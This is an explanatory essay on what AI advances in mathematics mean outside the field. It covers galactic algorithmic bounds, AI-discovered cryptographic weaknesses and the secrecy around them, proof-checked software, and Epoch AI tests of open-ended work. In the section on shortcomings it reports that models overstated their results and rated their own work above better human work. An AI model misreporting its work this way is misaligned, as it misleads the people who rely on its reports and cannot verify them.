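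DeepTech reports an even larger gain in formalization. Around September 2026, a team of four, led by a former student of the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau, used AI to write millions of lines of Lean and became the first to machine-verify the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Thomas Hales's project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken eleven years. Etingof and Gerovitch would like mathematicians to use AI to repair and formalize much more of the existing literature.

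Some early-career researchers have benefited too. One respondent works on several projects at once and spends more time on how the pieces fit together, but expects AI to overtake people at that as well within a year or two. Another gets stuck less often, but has missed obvious ideas because they weren't among the model's suggestions.

In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich respond to claims that mathematics is "solved" and that students should leave the field. Kontorovich argues that people will go on doing mathematics for money and that universities will still want to hire experts. The AlphaEvolve work gives some support to his point about experts, since Georgiev and colleagues always got much better results when the user was an expert on the problem. A small team can attempt more with AI if one member already knows the subject well,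 and universities that train fewer doctoral students will produce fewer such people.

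## Who benefits outside mathematics

AI's mathematics could benefit people outside the field if engineers use a new theorem or algorithm, or if the systems that found it turn out to be good at other work. So far the theorems have had little practical effect outside cryptography, where they can do harm as well as good. The systems have been useful for work that a computer can check, but the evidence that they are useful for other work is much weaker.

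### Why a better bound need not give a faster program

The Fourier transform converts a list of measurements, such as the air pressure at successive moments in a sound recording, into the strength of each frequency. Music files, medical scanners and wireless networks depend on it. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements. Since the 1960s programmers have used the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

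In October 2026 OpenAI's model found a method that beats n log n. Aaronson gives its running time as n times log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". If L stands for log n in base 2, the comparison looks like this:

```text
old method:      n × L
new method:      n × L^0.9999999999999
fraction saved:  about 10⁻¹³ × ln L
```

| Measurements | Steps with the old method | Steps saved |
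|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 0.000000002 |
| 1 million | about 20 million | about 0.000006 |
| 1 trillion | about 40 trillion | about 15 |

At a billion steps a second, either method would take about 11 hours to process a trillion measurements, with the new one finishing 15 billionths of a second sooner. The new method would halve the work only if the number of measurements were 2 raised to a power with about three trillion digits.

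Even these tiny savings exist only if both methods do the same amount of work per step. A bound such as n log n describes how the number of steps grows but leaves out a constant factor. If the new method needed a billionth more work per step, it would be slower for any list that could exist in the observable universe.

A much bigger theoretical gain can be useless for the same reason. On November 24 OpenAI reduced the bound to roughly n√L and proved that no method of the same general type can do better, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For a million measurements, √L is about 4.5, so the new method would be about 4.5 times as fast if its overhead were no higher. If its overhead were 100 times higher, it would be faster only for lists whose length has more than 3,000 digits.

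Matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers, has more obvious commercial value because it makes up most of the arithmetic in AI models. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Aaronson lists an October result that lowers the best known exponent from about 2.373 to 9/4, and OpenAI proved in November that 9/4 is the lowest possible. The exponent doesn't include the new method's overhead, which determines how large the tables must be before it saves time. With 1,000 times the overhead of the school method, it would be faster for tables with more than 10,000 rows, and developers would want it immediately. With a million times the overhead, it would be faster only above 100 million rows, where a single table takes about 40 petabytes to store.

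Other results prove that something exists without giving a practical way to find it. One October paper shows that a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on its data if it could consult the right reference function. Aaronson, who had posed the question with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, points out that the paper gives no efficient way to construct that function.

Engineers may also already have a method that is good enough. Leech and colleagues rate the practicality of the quasi-Riemann result as "none", because the algorithms it makes deterministic already have fast randomized versions. In testing for primes, for example, a single randomly chosen value exposes a composite number at least three times out of four. A composite number therefore passes 40 such checks less than once in 10²⁴ attempts, which is certain enough for any bank.

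A theorem can also rule out a technology. In November AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a type of quantum speed-up that most experts didn't believe in, and that it doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

On October 9 Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas. Theorems have become useful long after publication before, as when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built the RSA encryption system in 1977 on a theorem that Leonhard Euler had published in 1763. But people remember the theorems that became useful and forget the many that did not, so such examples are weak evidence of how often theorems become useful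 or how long it takes.

### Cryptography

Cryptography is the exception because the relevant software is already widely used. Much of it relies on the difficulty of problems like splitting 8051 into 83 × 97, but with numbers hundreds of digits long. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto lists bank logins, private calls and home Wi-Fi among the things cryptography protects. If someone finds a much easier way to solve such a problem, it could affect these uses before anyone develops a new product.

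Organisations were already replacing much of this software because a large enough quantum computer could break the most common systems. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics (NIST, 2026). Several use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported AI's first findings in this area: a serious weakness in HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at testing cryptography, because the world was choosing its next set of standards. A scheme is easy to abandon before people rely on it. Green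 made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography could be based on.

On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, came out the same day. Anthropic had shown the results to several panel members two weeks earlier. The main result is a better bound for an attack by a quantum computer, and it has the same limitation as the new Fourier method. Against the standards in use, the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than the best known attacks need. The panel calls this scale "galactic". Other results in the set strengthen the case for a different kind of lattice system.

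CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It still advises organisations to continue the switch, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also concluded that the lattice results do not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

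The panel mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on some lattice problems that build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI had announced only five weeks earlier. These attacks are early support for Aaronson's expectation that others will use the new ideas, although this use is still theoretical and would help attackers most.

### The findings that the companies withheld

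On December 2, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies linked the discoveries to the models' success on unsolved mathematical problems. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

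In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They said that the weaknesses are not present in the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the published lattice results.

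Outsiders cannot check any of this. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can verify a complete break of a cryptographic system by running the code, while a subtler improvement may need a formal proof and an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. Either check requires the company to share the code or proof involved. The best confirmation so far comes from Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He had learned of it from the US through classified channels.

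NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the statement seems to refer to the published lattice results, so it may not be an independent judgment on the secret ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the first to benefit from the early warning. They know which of their systems are exposed, and they have moved their switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Governments and at least one other company, Cloudflare, were also briefed. Everyone else has only the general advice to hurry. That advice is still useful because the remedy is to adopt the new standards whichever older algorithm turns out to be weak, but an organisation with thousands of systems would like to know which to replace first.

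Most people will need to do very little. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic and that devices with automatic updates will get the rest of the protection. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Old devices that no longer receive updates will not get the new protection. Updates also cannot protect encrypted data that somebody copied before the switch.

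Secrecy also causes harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets. Soghoian says well-connected people posted contradictory hints about which algorithms are affected, while academic cryptographers stayed mostly silent. He fears a rushed upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems out of service.

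He also questions the NSA's role, because an agency that breaks codes can benefit when flawed encryption remains in use. Citing a December 6 Reuters report, he writes that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future results.

Withholding the methods seems right while so many systems remain exposed. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge, because the names would help defenders set priorities but also help attackers choose where to look. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so other developers may well follow. The companies point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research. Secrecy therefore probably gives organisations only limited time to switch, and its value depends on how many of them do.

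They will not all be quick. Britain still asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that this deadline is not optional. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* argues that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to. CIRG recommends that engineers design systems so that they can replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest, which would also help against future discoveries, whoever makes them.

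### Where mathematical ability carries over

Developers hope that practice on hard proofs also improves a model's general reasoning. The clearest evidence that the systems are useful outside mathematics comes from tasks whose results a computer can check as strictly as Lean checks a proof.

Outside mathematics, proof-checked software is the closest thing to formal mathematics, and its value does not depend on AI companies' promises. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, on large numbers of random programs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions. In CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof for most of its work, they found errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover, despite spending about six years of processor time looking for errors in the rest.

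Writing that proof by hand took years of expert work. Companies such as Harmonic now sell AI that writes such proofs. The December findings show one limit of this protection. Even a perfect proof that an encryption program follows its standard doesn't make the program secure if the mathematics behind the standard is weak.

A program that scores attempts at a problem can be useful even if it doesn't check proofs. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, the system that Georgiev and colleagues tried on 67 mathematical problems, had also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The improvement recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. As with the loaded dice, a program could score each attempt.

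Scientists in the most mathematical fields gain directly from solved problems. Aaronson's October list includes a theorem that limits how strongly the parts of certain two-dimensional quantum systems can depend on one another. Physicists care about such limits because weak dependence allows some computer simulations of materials to work. Biologists have less to gain from theorems, and experiments with living cells give slower and less certain feedback than a proof checker does.

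### Where it falls short

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both models are strong at mathematics, and they had scored almost the same on the conjectures about integer sequences.

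A likely reason for the failure on the training task is that testing an idea about training takes an expensive experiment whose result depends partly on chance, whereas Lean checks each step of a proof cheaply and exactly. A model working on a proof can therefore discard many more bad ideas for the same money. The lack of a score can't explain the failure, because the training task had a measurable result. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

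The models also overstated their results in their reports. Lean would reject a proof that didn't establish its stated result, but in most fields a person has to notice the overstatement. Such reports could mislead a manager or a scientist who uses AI in a field they don't know well.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the way to that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A customer who compared only benchmark scores would have missed this difference, because the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

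On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so having a model judge the results would not have fixed the problem. They did better on more clearly defined tasks, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor. The tasks came from one organization and may not represent work in other offices, but they are closer to ordinary professional work than proving a conjecture in Lean is.

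In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's November study is evidence of a gap, but a single round of tests cannot show that it is growing. The October study suggests that "verifiable" is a little too broad, because a task can have a numerical score and still be hard for AI if every measurement is slow, expensive or noisy.

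Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In cryptography, for example, models found the weaknesses within months, but replacing the affected software will take years. Benefits could be delayed in the same way, since a hospital or factory also has to change how it works before a new method helps anyone.

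### Gains and risks for each group

| Group | Gain | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | More capable products, and early knowledge of weaknesses in their own systems | Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch to early 2027 | Customers expect the same quality in open-ended work, and Epoch AI's November study did not find it |
| Other scientists | Answers to theoretical questions, and better searches where a program can score the results | Physicists have a new theorem on quantum systems, and AlphaEvolve improved the use of data centers | Reports can overstate a result, with no proof checker to reject it |
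| Software users | Fewer errors in code that comes with a formal proof | Yang and colleagues found no errors in the proved part of CompCert | The proof may cover the wrong property or rest on weak mathematics |
| Governments | Time to protect sensitive networks | The NSA and the NCSC learned of the weaknesses before the public | They depend on companies to report discoveries, and some agencies can gain from leaving a weakness in place |
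| The public | Safer encryption through automatic updates, and perhaps later uses of the new ideas | Post-quantum encryption covers about 70% of British internet traffic, but the October theorems had no known direct use | Old devices and previously copied data stay exposed, and rushed upgrades can interrupt services |
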